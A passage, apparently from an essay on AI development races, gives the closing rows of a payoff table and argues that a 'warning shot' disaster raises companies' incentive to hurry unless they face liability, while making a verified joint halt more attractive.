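| Disaster costs 1,000, with a 10% chance if it leads and 30% if its rival does | 0 | −300 | 300 |
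| As in the second row, but the leader also pays 600 in damages after a disaster | −220 | −200 | −20 |

In the first two rows, the advantage of leading stays at 100 after the warning shot. If each company believes it is more careful than its rivals, as most probably do, the warning shot more than doubles its incentive to hurry. Waiting becomes the better choice only when companies face liability.

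The calculation leaves out the possibility that neither company builds the system, in which case both get zero. Before the warning shot, a company that expected to win would have rejected a joint halt because it stood to gain 60. Afterwards, zero is better than either −100 or −200, so each company has a reason to accept a halt if it can check that the other is complying. A warning shot might therefore both speed up the race and make an agreement more attractive, and verification could decide which effect is stronger. If the leading American and Chinese developers slowed down together after a serious incident, with no new liability and no means of checking on each other, the model's pessimistic prediction would be wrong.
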